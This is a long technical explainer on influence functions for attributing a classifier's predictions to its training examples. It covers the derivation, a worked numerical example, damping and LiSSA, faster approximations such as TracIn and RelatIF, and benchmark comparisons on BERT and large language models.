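Scoring every training example requires retraining the classifier once per example. That means 10,000 fine-tuning runs for a BERT classifier like those of Han and colleagues, and nearly 400,000 for one trained on all of MNLI. The retrained classifiers could be reused for any number of test inputs, but few people have the computing resources to train them. An influence function estimates the scores using only the original classifier.

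The idea comes from statistics. Jaeckel described a version of it in 1972, and Cook used a related one in 1977 to find influential observations in linear regression. The datasets were tiny by current standards, and one example from 1980 fitted 10 parameters to 24 data points. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted the method to models with many more parameters, including neural networks.

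### Deriving the formula

Removing an example is an abrupt change, but one can also change its weight gradually. Let $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_j L(z_j, \theta)$ be the average loss on the $n$ training examples. Adding $\varepsilon$ times the loss on $z_i$ gives new best parameters:

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z_i, \theta)$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the original parameters. With $\varepsilon = -\frac{1}{n}$, the added term cancels the example's share of the average, which corresponds to removing the example.

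At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every $\varepsilon$

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

The left side stays at zero as $\varepsilon$ changes, so its derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ must also be zero. At $\varepsilon = 0$ this derivative is

$$H \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta) = 0$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ with respect to the parameters. Solving for the rate of change gives

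$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta)$$

The gradient shows which way the example pushes the parameters. The Hessian measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction, and multiplying by its inverse makes the same push move the parameters farther in directions where the loss curves less.

Multiplying by $-\frac{1}{n}$ gives the estimated move after removal, $\frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta)$. By the chain rule, the test loss then changes by about

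$$\frac{1}{n} \nabla L_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta)$$

The influence-function estimate uses two linear approximations, one for how the parameters change with the training example's weight and another for how the test loss changes with the parameters.

### An example with four numbers

Suppose the model has a single parameter $\theta$, the loss on a training value $y$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$, and the four training values are 1, 2, 3 and 10. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so $\theta = 4$. Each loss has a second derivative of 1, so $H = 1$. The gradient for a value $y$ is $\theta - y$, which is −6 for the value 10. The formula predicts that removing 10 will change $\theta$ by −6/4 = −1.5. The actual change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

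For a test value of 2, the loss is 2 and its gradient is also 2. The results for all four training values are:

| Removed value | Estimated move of θ | True move | Estimated change in test loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 10 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 | −2 |

For each removal, the actual change in $\theta$ is 4/3 of the estimate, or $n/(n-1)$ times the estimate for $n$ training values. The estimate is too small because the formula uses the curvature of all four losses, but only three remain after a removal. With 10,000 training values, the ratio would be 1.0001.

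The estimated change in the test loss for the value 10 has a second error. The estimate is a fall of 3, but the loss is only 2 and can't go below zero. The formula assumes that the loss keeps falling at its initial rate, although it flattens out as $\theta$ approaches 2. This makes the estimated fall too large, even though the estimated move in $\theta$ is too small.

The estimates still put the four values in the right order. The most supportive value is 1, even though 2 equals the test value, because removing 1 raises the mean more than removing 2 does. Influence can therefore rank training examples differently than similarity to the test example does.

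### The sign and the label

Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of giving an example more weight, so examples that lower the test loss have negative values. Han and colleagues reverse the sign and define the influence score as

$$-\frac{dL_{\text{test}}}{d\varepsilon} = \nabla L_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta)$$

Supporting examples then have positive scores and opposing examples have negative ones. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sign. The factor $\frac{1}{n}$ is left out because it is the same for every example. In the example with four numbers, the scores are 6, 4, 2 and −12.

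Those scores add up to zero because the training gradients cancel at a minimum of the training loss. Han and colleagues also standardize the scores for each test input by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. When the model is at a minimum, the mean is already zero, so this changes only the scale. If training stopped before reaching a minimum, the mean may differ from zero, and a weakly supporting example can end up with a negative standardized score.

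They compute the test loss for the label that the classifier predicted, $-\log \hat p_{\hat y}$, so that the scores explain its decision, as in word leave-one-out. With two classes, switching to the other label multiplies every score by $-p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted label, so the factor is −9 at $p = 0.9$. This reverses the ranking. For a misclassified input, whether they use the predicted or the true label therefore determines which training examples count as supporting and which as opposing.

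Koh and Liang used the correct label to trace an error in a logistic regression model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. The training data included 24 children, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, so that three of the remaining four had, and the new model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four remaining children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patients. The child who had not returned pushed the model toward the correct label, and the other three pushed it away. If influence were measured for the predicted label instead, those three would be the supporting examples.

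This artifact was less clear in the model's parameters. Fourteen of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature that marked a patient as a child.

### Which examples get large scores

In logistic regression with two classes, the influence score is

$$\pm (1 - p_{\text{test}})(1 - p_i)\, x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x_i$$

where $x_i$ holds the features of the training example, $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to its label, and $x_{\text{test}}$ and $p_{\text{test}}$ are the same for the test input. The sign is positive if the two labels match.

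The factor $1 - p_i$ is 0.01 for a training example whose label the model gives a probability of 0.99, and 0.5 for one whose label it gives a probability of 0.5. Examples that the model fits easily therefore have little influence, while unusual or mislabeled examples can have a lot. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a spam email dataset and used influence to find the errors. Checking the emails with the most influence on their own loss first repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest loss first.

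The inverse Hessian also affects which training examples seem to help or hurt. Koh and Liang trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and many training images with the same label as the test image hurt the prediction. Without $H^{-1}$, every image with the test image's label would seem to help and every other image would seem to hurt, because pixel values are never negative. Word counts are never negative either, so leaving out $H^{-1}$ would have the same effect in a text classifier based on them.

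For text, the inverse Hessian also reduces the weight of common patterns. In *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) show that for a simple bag-of-words model it amounts to a form of TF-IDF, a formula from search engines that gives rare words more weight than frequent ones. They also compared ten factual sentences and their paraphrases using gradients from a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT language model. Unrelated sentences generally looked less alike with the inverse Hessian than without it, so the paraphrases stood out more. With only ten pairs, the comparison illustrates the effect but is weak evidence for it.

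### Assumptions that BERT breaks

The derivation assumes that the average loss is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction and has only one minimum, so retraining from any starting point leads to the same parameters. BERT's loss has many minima, and the one that training reaches depends on the starting weights and the order of the examples. The formula describes a small shift from the current parameters, so its result is closer to that of continuing to train the existing model without the example than to that of training a new one, as Bae, Ng and colleagues point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022).

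It also assumes that training has reached the minimum. Han and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for only three passes through the data, and stopping early is normal practice. If the average gradient is still some nonzero $g$, one further step toward the minimum of a quadratic approximation, called a Newton step, changes the parameters by about

$$-H^{-1}\big(g + \varepsilon \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta)\big)$$

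Koh and Liang note that the term with $g$ is the same whichever example one reweights. That term reflects unfinished training, and the influence function captures the rest. This is a good reason to trust the ranking of examples more than the absolute effects, but the argument holds only close to a minimum.

Finally, removing the example has to be a small change. Its size depends on the example's share of the curvature, which can be large even when the example is one of 10,000. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects for this by dividing each estimated parameter change by $1 - h_i$, where $h_i$ is the example's leverage. In the example with four numbers, $h_i$ is 1/4, so the correction multiplies the estimate by exactly $n/(n-1)$. In logistic regression without a penalty on large parameters, the leverages add up to the number of parameters. With 512 parameters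 and 1,024 examples, the average leverage is 0.5, and dividing by $1 - 0.5$ doubles the estimated change.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on logistic regression models, including one that classified IMDB reviews from 512 numbers computed by BERT. The corrected and uncorrected estimates were similar when there were many more reviews than parameters. With fewer reviews, the uncorrected estimates became too small, while the corrected ones stayed accurate. The four BERT layers that Han and colleagues fine-tuned have about 28 million parameters, or 2,800 per training example, so a single example could plausibly change the curvature a lot in some directions.

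Removing several examples at once makes the problem worse. In the earlier example, removing 3 and 10 lowers the mean by 2.5, but the two estimated changes add up to only −1.25. Correcting each for leverage brings the total to −1.67, which is still too small because each correction accounts for only one removal. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) proposes also dividing by the share of examples that remain. In its tests on logistic regression, this was much more accurate than the leverage correction alone, especially for large removals.

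The formula also requires second derivatives, which is less of a problem for BERT because its activation function is smooth. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss consists of two straight lines that meet at a corner. The second derivative is zero on both lines, however close an example is to the corner, and the formula greatly overestimated the effects of removal. Rounding off the corner for the influence calculation, without retraining the classifier, raised the correlation between estimated and true effects to 0.95.

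### Damping

A network's loss can curve downward in some directions, and the inverse Hessian gives the estimated parameter change the wrong sign in those directions. In directions where the loss is almost flat, the estimate can be enormous. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction by replacing $H$ with $H + \lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

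In the example with four numbers, a damping of 0.5 raises the curvature from 1 to 1.5 and shrinks the estimated move for the value 10 from −1.5 to −1.0. Bae and colleagues explain that damping has the same effect as adding a penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \theta - \hat\theta \rVert^2$, for moving away from the trained parameters. Retraining with this penalty and without the value 10 moves $\theta$ by −1.2. The damped formula approximates this move rather than the −2 from ordinary retraining.

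Damping shrinks all scores by the same factor when the model has one parameter, but with many parameters it can also change their order. Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another. Without damping, a gradient of the same size moves the parameters 1,000 times as far in the second direction. With a damping of 0.003, the ratio is about 250, and with a damping of 1 it is about 2. As $\lambda$ grows, the inverse Hessian matters less, and the ranking approaches one based on the plain dot product of the two gradients.

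Damping makes every curvature positive only if $\lambda$ is larger than the strongest downward curvature, which isn't always small in neural networks. Many researchers therefore replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which combines the first derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters and the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. With cross-entropy loss, it never has negative curvature, but it can have zero curvature in some directions, so it needs damping too. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids inverting either matrix by estimating influence from statistics of randomly sampled parameters near the trained ones.

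### Computing the scores without the full matrix

A Hessian for 28 million parameters has about 800 trillion entries. Storing it with four bytes per entry would take more than 3 petabytes, and inverting it would be harder still. But the influence scores only need the product of the inverse Hessian and one vector, the gradient of the test loss. Koh and Liang compute this product once per test input:

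$$s_{\text{test}} = H^{-1} \nabla L_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta)$$

The score of each training example is then the dot product of $s_{\text{test}}$ and that example's gradient.

To find $s_{\text{test}}$, one must multiply the Hessian by a vector $v$ without writing out the matrix. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$. One can approximate it by computing the gradient at $\hat\theta$ and at $\hat\theta + \delta v$ for a small $\delta$, subtracting, and dividing by $\delta$. An exact method computes the dot product of the gradient and $v$, then differentiates the result. For one training example, either method takes about as long as computing a few gradients.

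The conjugate gradient method uses these products to minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2} t^\top H t - v^\top t$$

where $v$ is now the gradient of the test loss. The gradient of this expression is $Ht - v$, which is zero when $t = H^{-1}v$, so the minimum is the vector one wants. Each step moves $t$ in a new direction, chosen so that it does not undo the progress of earlier steps. An exact answer can take as many steps as there are parameters, though far fewer usually give a good approximation. However, every step requires a pass through the whole training set.

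LiSSA avoids these full passes. It comes from *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (2016), which developed it for training models with convex losses. For a single number $h$ between 0 and 2,

$$\frac{1}{h} = 1 + (1 - h) + (1 - h)^2 + \dots$$

and the same series works for a matrix whose curvatures all lie in that range. LiSSA adds up the terms as follows:

1. Start with $u_0 = v$, the gradient of the test loss.
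2. Draw a few random training examples and compute $\tilde H_j u_{j-1}$, where $\tilde H_j$ is the Hessian of the loss on those examples alone.
3. Set $u_j = v + u_{j-1} - \tilde H_j u_{j-1}$.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until $u_j$ settles down, and use it as $s_{\text{test}}$.

With one parameter, a curvature of 0.5 and $v = 1$, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the correct answer of 2. With a curvature of 3, they are 1, −1, 3, −5 and so on, and diverge. Dividing the loss by a scaling factor fixes this. Dividing by 10 reduces the curvature to 0.3, so the values approach 3.33, and dividing that by 10 gives the correct answer of 0.333. But scaling also slows LiSSA down in flat directions, so stopping too early underestimates the moves in those directions, much as extra damping would.

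Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps, drawing one example per step. The runs drew 50,000 examples in total, fewer than the 55,000 in the training set, but the resulting scores closely matched leave-one-out retraining on a logistic regression model for handwritten digits. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential examples.

Klochkov and Liu show that LiSSA is equivalent to ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the expression that conjugate gradients minimize, with a step size of one divided by the scaling factor. It follows that the scaling factor should be at least the largest curvature plus the damping, and that the number of steps should grow with the ratio of the scaling factor to the damping. The batch must also exceed a minimum size that depends on the Hessian, so one example per step is not always enough. For Mistral, a language model with 7 billion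 parameters, they estimated a largest curvature of about 5,600. With a damping of 5, they recommend at least 2,000 steps with 200 tokens each, which is less than one typical training text per step.

### Ten minutes per test input

Han and colleagues applied LiSSA to their BERT classifiers for sentiment and NLI and computed gradients only for the parameters they had fine-tuned. The scores therefore measure the influence of the fine-tuning data but not of the text used to pretrain BERT.

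They used a damping of 0.003, a scaling factor of 10,000 and a single run of 2,500 steps with eight examples per step. The run made 20,000 draws, equivalent to two passes through each classifier's 10,000 training examples. They chose the damping so that LiSSA would converge in a reasonable time, and checked that it did for every test input they analyzed.

These numbers are consistent only if the damping is applied after the division by the scaling factor. Damping applied before the division would multiply the remaining error in a flat direction by 1 − 0.003/10,000 at each step, leaving more than 99.9% of it after 2,500 steps. Damping applied afterward multiplies the error by 0.997 per step, leaving only about 0.05%, but it is equivalent to damping the unscaled Hessian by 0.003 × 10,000 = 30. This would make curvatures of 0.001 and 1 almost indistinguishable, so the inverse Hessian would affect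 the scores mainly through the directions of highest curvature. The contribution of the other directions would be close to a constant times the dot product of the gradients in those directions.

AllenNLP, a software library for language research, adopted the same LiSSA settings as its defaults. According to Klochkov and Liu's analysis, suitable settings depend on the model's curvature, so these may not work for another classifier.

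Scoring all 10,000 training examples for one test input took about ten minutes on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. At that rate, the 50 sentiment sentences and 30 HANS pairs that Han and colleagues analyzed would take a little over 13 hours. If the time grew in proportion to the training set, one test input would take about six and a half hours with all of MNLI. Many researchers therefore use faster approximations.

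## Faster ways to rank training examples

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on training example $i$, and $g_{\text{test}}$ the gradient of the loss on the test input. The influence score is then

$$g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

The influence-function score is slow to compute because it requires the inverse Hessian and gradients over millions of parameters for every training example. Each faster method skips part of this computation, and some also ignore the labels.

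### Keeping only the last layer

The simplest way to speed up the ranking is to treat every layer below the last as fixed. The last layer of a two-class BERT classifier has 1,538 parameters, so its Hessian has about 2.4 million entries and is small enough to invert directly, without LiSSA.

Gradients also take a simple form here. Let $h$ be the vector that the last layer receives for a text, and let $\rho$ be the residual, which is the vector of predicted probabilities minus 1 for the labeled class. For the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, with the first class as the label, $\rho$ is (−0.1, 0.1). The gradient with respect to the layer's weights is $\rho h^\top$, so the dot product of two gradients is

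$$(\rho_i \cdot \rho_{\text{test}})\,(h_i \cdot h_{\text{test}})$$

One factor compares the model's errors and the other compares the texts. As in logistic regression, examples that the model fits well get low scores, even when their texts are very similar to the test input.

### Leaving out the Hessian

Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix leaves the gradient dot product, $g_{\text{test}} \cdot g_i$. Dividing it by the lengths of both gradients gives the gradient cosine.

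Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, arrive at both measures without starting from influence functions. Suppose one adjusts the parameters just enough to change the output for an input $x$ by $\varepsilon$. The output for another input $x'$ then changes by about

$$\varepsilon\, \frac{\nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x')}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2}$$

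Suppose a small parameter update changes the network's output for one input by $\varepsilon$. If it also changes the output for a second input by close to $\varepsilon$, the network can hardly change one output without changing the other, so it treats the inputs as similar. The dot product and the cosine of the two output gradients are symmetric versions of this measure. Charpiat and colleagues use gradients of the output because gradients of the loss also depend on the labels, and late in training the loss gradients can mostly reflect label noise. Methods for ranking training examples normally use gradients of the loss.

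### One example at the top of every list

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the loss has a curvature of 1 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second. The model fits training examples A and B well, so their gradients are short. Example C is mislabeled and has a long gradient. The gradients of two test inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each cell below gives the scores for these two inputs:

| Example | Gradient | Dot product | Influence score | Gradient cosine | RelatIF |
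|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 and 0 | 0.2 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| B | (0, 0.2) | 0 and 0.2 | 0 and 0.4 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| C | (3, 3) | 3 and 3 | 3 and 6 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.45 and 0.89 |

The dot product and the influence score both rank C first for both test inputs, although A's gradient points in exactly the same direction as one input's and B's in the same direction as the other's. C's gradient is 21 times as long as A's, so C would have a larger dot product than A even if its cosine with the test input were only 0.05. The normalized scores rank A first for one input and B first for the other.

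RelatIF comes from Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*. They look for the training example that changes the test loss most when reweighting it may move the parameters only a fixed distance. This means dividing the influence score by the length of the move:

$$\frac{g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_i}{\lVert H^{-1} g_i \rVert}$$

A second version instead limits the expected change in the model's losses and divides by $\sqrt{g_i^\top H^{-1} g_i}$, the square root of the example's influence on itself.

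Barshan and colleagues used influence functions and RelatIF to list the five most supportive training images for each of 10,000 test images, for a network trained on small photographs. The influence-function lists contained only 4,869 different images out of a possible 50,000, and the network gave these images' labels an average probability of 0.51. The RelatIF lists contained about 26,430 different images, whose labels had an average probability of 0.93.

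Normalization also changes what the score measures. Plain influence scores rank C first because removing it would, by their estimate, affect both predictions more than removing A or B. Barshan and colleagues removed the top example for each of 100 handwritten digits and retrained. Removing the examples chosen by influence functions changed the parameters about ten times as much as removing those chosen by RelatIF. Plain influence scores are therefore better for finding bad examples that affect many predictions, and normalized scores are better for finding examples specific to one prediction.

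In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) checked how often the top-ranked training example belonged to the class the model had predicted. Across image, text and table datasets, the average was 37% for influence functions, 70% for the gradient dot product, 78% for RelatIF and 99.6% for the gradient cosine. They recommend the gradient cosine because people are unlikely to accept a picture of a dog as the reason for the prediction "cat". But this tests whether explanations look sensible, and an example from another class can still have a large effect on a prediction.

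### Following the model through training

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which adds up an example's effects during training. Whenever training uses the example, the parameters move by $-\eta g_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and the test loss falls by about $\eta\, g_{\text{test}} \cdot g_i$. Because it is impractical to replay every step, TracIn uses a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

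$$\sum_k \eta_k\, g_{\text{test}}(\theta_k) \cdot g_i(\theta_k)$$

This method needs no Hessian and does not assume that training reached a minimum. With only the last checkpoint, it reduces to the gradient dot product, which *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes as a common shortcut. The last checkpoint may be a poor choice, however. In a network for handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did, because gradients become small once the loss has flattened.

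TracIn also gives credit to both copies of a duplicated training example, whereas leave-one-out retraining may give little to either, because removing one copy leaves the other in place. Similarly, deleting "great" from a text changes the prediction little when "superb" is still there.

Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in an image dataset and ranked the examples by each example's influence on its own loss. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the changed labels, compared with less than half for last-layer influence functions. This is good evidence that TracIn finds wrong labels, but it doesn't show how well TracIn predicts the effect of removing an example.

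TracIn does not normalize gradients, so misclassified training examples keep appearing in its lists of influential examples. Pruthi and colleagues filtered them out when they examined a classifier that assigns Wikipedia abstracts to categories. After this filtering, the three strongest opposing examples for an article about a Spanish president, correctly labeled as an office holder, were articles about artists. Two of the artists were also politicians and the third was a politician's son, which suggests that political words had become weak evidence for the artist category.

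### Representer points and nearest neighbors

Representer points, from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, divide a prediction among the training examples. Suppose the training loss includes a penalty $\lambda \lVert U \rVert^2$ on the last layer's weights $U$. Where the gradient of this loss is zero,

$$U = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n} \sum_i \rho_i h_i^\top$$

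Multiplying both sides by $h_{\text{test}}$ gives the class scores for the test input, before the softmax, as a sum over the training examples. Example $i$ contributes

$$-\frac{\rho_i}{2\lambda n}\,(h_i \cdot h_{\text{test}})$$

The sum is exact, but an example's contribution differs from the effect of removing it, because retraining would also change the other examples' residuals. For the same two-class model, representer points rank examples in the same order as last-layer gradient dot products, so they also favor examples with a high loss.

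Most classifiers do not meet the condition on the gradient, so Yeh and colleagues train a new last layer to imitate the old one. For an image classifier, this training took less than a minute, and the new layer reproduced the classifier's outputs almost perfectly. Pruthi and colleagues object that the scores then describe a slightly different model.

One can also drop the residuals and rank training examples by how similar their vectors $h$ are to the test example's, using Euclidean distance, cosine or dot product. *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020) uses such neighbors to trace predictions to training examples and to look for artifacts. Because neighbor search ignores the labels, it cannot separate examples that support a prediction from those that oppose it.

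With two classes, the difference from the gradient cosine is smaller than it looks, because all residuals point in one of two opposite directions. The last-layer gradient cosine is then the cosine of the two vectors $h$, with its sign reversed if the labels differ.

### Searching for neighbors before computing influence

*FastIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020) keeps the influence formula but applies it only to the test input's nearest neighbors. It also speeds up LiSSA by using one training example per step and averaging up to four runs, which can be done in parallel.

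For a BERT classifier trained on all of MNLI, scoring every training example took more than two hours per test input. Scoring only the 1,000 nearest neighbors took 10.9 minutes. Adding the faster version of LiSSA reduced this to 3.1 minutes, and using four graphics cards reduced it to 1.5 minutes.

However, the neighbor search misses many influential examples. The 50,000 nearest neighbors included close to 60% of the most influential examples, and the 5,000 nearest included only about 20%. Random selections of the same sizes would include about 13% and 1.3%. Guo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.998 between the fast and full scores with 1,000 neighbors, but this comparison can only cover examples that have both scores, so it supports the faster LiSSA and not the neighbor search.

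In a retraining test, removing up to 100 supporting examples raised the test loss and removing opposing ones lowered it. The fast and full methods did about equally well, even though the fast one could choose only from the neighbors.

### A comparison on BERT

*An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021) compared most of these methods on two BERT classifiers, one trained on SST-2's 6,920 training sentences and the other on 10,000 pairs from MNLI. For one SST-2 test input, influence scores over BERT's top five layers took about 5 minutes to compute on a 2015 graphics card. Last-layer scores took less than 0.01 seconds, and neighbor search took less than 0.0001 seconds. For all 1,821 test sentences, that is about six days for the top five layers and less than 0.2 seconds for neighbor search.

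In rankings of 500 training examples for 100 test inputs, influence scores from the last layer correlated highly with those from the top five layers. Influence functions ranked examples much as the gradient dot product did, and RelatIF ranked them much as gradient cosine similarity did. Nearest-neighbor rankings correlated only modestly with gradient rankings.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest that the Hessian may therefore be unnecessary. But they ran LiSSA with a large scaling factor, which can act like heavy damping and make influence scores resemble gradient dot products. This setting may explain some of the agreement between the two scores.

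They then removed the top 50 or top 500 training examples for each of 50 test inputs and retrained, using only the last-layer versions of the gradient methods. The table shows the average fall in the probability of the originally predicted class:

| Ranking | SST-2, top 50 | SST-2, top 500 | MNLI, top 50 | MNLI, top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Neighbors, Euclidean distance | 0.028 | 0.540 | 0.102 | 0.266 |
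| Neighbors, cosine | 0.072 | 0.430 | 0.088 | 0.306 |
| Neighbors, dot product | 0.059 | 0.513 | 0.106 | 0.273 |
| Influence function | 0.054 | 0.526 | 0.042 | 0.407 |
| Representer points | 0.114 | 0.490 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| RelatIF | 0.071 | 0.537 | 0.068 | 0.347 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 0.516 | 0.022 | 0.446 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.082 | 0.528 | 0.030 | 0.279 |

The random results have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so many of the differences with 50 examples could be noise. With 500 examples, every method had a large effect. Neighbor search did about as well as the gradient methods on SST-2 but somewhat worse than most of them on MNLI.

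So neighbor search can find a group of examples that a prediction depends on, with almost no computation. The test does not show that the individual scores, or even the order of examples within the group, are correct. Very different lists of examples can have similar effects if many training examples support the same prediction.

Random removal is also a weak baseline because it takes examples from all classes. The other lists probably contain mostly examples of the predicted class, and removing 500 of those could lower that class's probability even if they had little else in common with the test input. A random selection from the predicted class would have been a better comparison.

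Another test compared each method's ranking for the trained classifier with its ranking for a randomly initialized one. Similar rankings would mean that the method's results depended little on what the classifier had learned. On MNLI, the correlations between the two rankings ranged from −0.002 to 0.053. On SST-2, they were −0.296 for influence functions, −0.290 for the gradient dot product and −0.217 for representer points, but within 0.06 of zero for the other methods. Pezeshkpour and colleagues take this as a sign that gradient methods without normalization may be inferior, though they do not explain why the correlations are negative.

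They also used the training sentences themselves as test inputs. On SST-2, neighbor search by distance or cosine always ranked the sentence itself first, and the gradient cosine did so 95.9% of the time. Influence functions, the gradient dot product and representer points did so only 0.01% of the time, because the same few examples with large gradients topped every list. These three methods are therefore poor at finding similar examples, but their scores could still be correct, since an example that the model already fits well may have very little influence, even on itself.

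### Curvature for language models

The Hessian is the main obstacle to computing influence functions for large language models. K-FAC approximates it one layer at a time and ignores connections between layers. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) explain in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* that K-FAC uses each layer's inputs $a$ and the gradients $\delta$ of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. It replaces the layer's part of the Gauss–Newton Hessian with $A \otimes S$, the Kronecker product of two small matrices. $A$ is the average of $aa^\top$ over the training texts, and $S$ is the average of $\delta\delta^\top$.

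K-FAC approximates a layer's part of the Hessian as the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, $A$, computed from the layer's inputs $a$, and $S$, computed from the loss gradients $\delta$ at its outputs. Each matrix can be inverted separately, and multiplying a gradient matrix $G$ by the inverse Hessian becomes $S^{-1} G A^{-1}$. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has 2.4 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 5.6 trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have 10 million. The approximation treats $a$ and $\delta$ as if they varied independently. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one from actual gradients.

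Both methods still need every training example's gradient. Recomputing these gradients for each new set of test inputs is slow, but storing them takes a lot of space. Random projection shrinks them by multiplying each gradient matrix by small random matrices on both sides, which approximately preserves dot products. For the layer described above, dividing both dimensions by 8 leaves 36,864 numbers instead of 2.4 million. LoGRA and TrackStar store such compressed gradients and estimate the curvature from them. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, TrackStar's estimate also uses the gradients of the test inputs. Like TrackStar's developers, they scale the vectors to length one so that outliers do not dominate, much as RelatIF does.

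*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the projected gradients further. It approximates each gradient matrix as the product of a column and a row, or as a sum of a few such products. With both dimensions divided by 4, the same layer's gradient has 147,456 numbers, but one column and one row together have only 960. The method also keeps only the strongest directions of curvature.

They compared methods on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, using about 233,000 training passages and 487 test passages. Quality is the rank correlation between the effects that the scores predict and the measured outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data:

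| Method | Quality | Storage | Time for 487 test passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of representations | 0.010 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.262 | 575 GiB | 241 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, small | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| LoRIF, large | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |

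The gradient dot product and LoGRA take the same amount of storage but differ more than fivefold in quality, so the Hessian clearly matters here. Representation similarity was nearly useless, although neighbor search had done well in the removal test on BERT. The models, tasks and tests all differ between the two results, and finding one group of examples that matters is easier than predicting the effects of many random changes to the data.

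On the 70-billion-parameter model Apertus, with 3.8 million training examples, LoRIF needed 334 GiB and took 223 seconds for 1,000 test inputs, while LoGRA needed 1,815 GiB and took 1,088 seconds. One training step on LoRIF's top examples raised the probability of the test outputs by 0.26%, compared with 0.18% for LoGRA's.

Heo and colleagues reduce storage further. They use EK-FAC to choose promising directions, refine these with the training gradients, and store only the sign of each resulting number, plus one scale per layer. For a model with 32 billion parameters, each training example takes 115.6 KB instead of 62.4 GB. A million examples would need about 116 GB, but preparing them at 0.247 seconds each would take almost three days on one Nvidia B200 graphics card.

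On GPT-2, Heo and colleagues' method with 96 KB per example predicted retraining results better than LoRIF and the other compression methods did with 1,536 KB. Retraining the models with 1 to 32 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so the researchers measured only how closely the compressed scores matched EK-FAC's rankings. Any errors in EK-FAC itself would not show up in that comparison.

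## Do influence scores predict what retraining does?

Influence functions estimate the result of retraining, so the obvious check is to retrain. Researchers have done this in several ways, and a good result in one kind of test does not guarantee a good result in another:

| Test | What researchers do | What the scores must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Single removal | Retrain without one example and compare the change in test loss with its score | The effects of individual examples |
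| Group removal | Retrain without the top-ranked examples and compare with removing random ones | The ranking, roughly |
| Random subsets | Train models on random parts of the data and predict their outputs by adding up scores | The totals of many scores |
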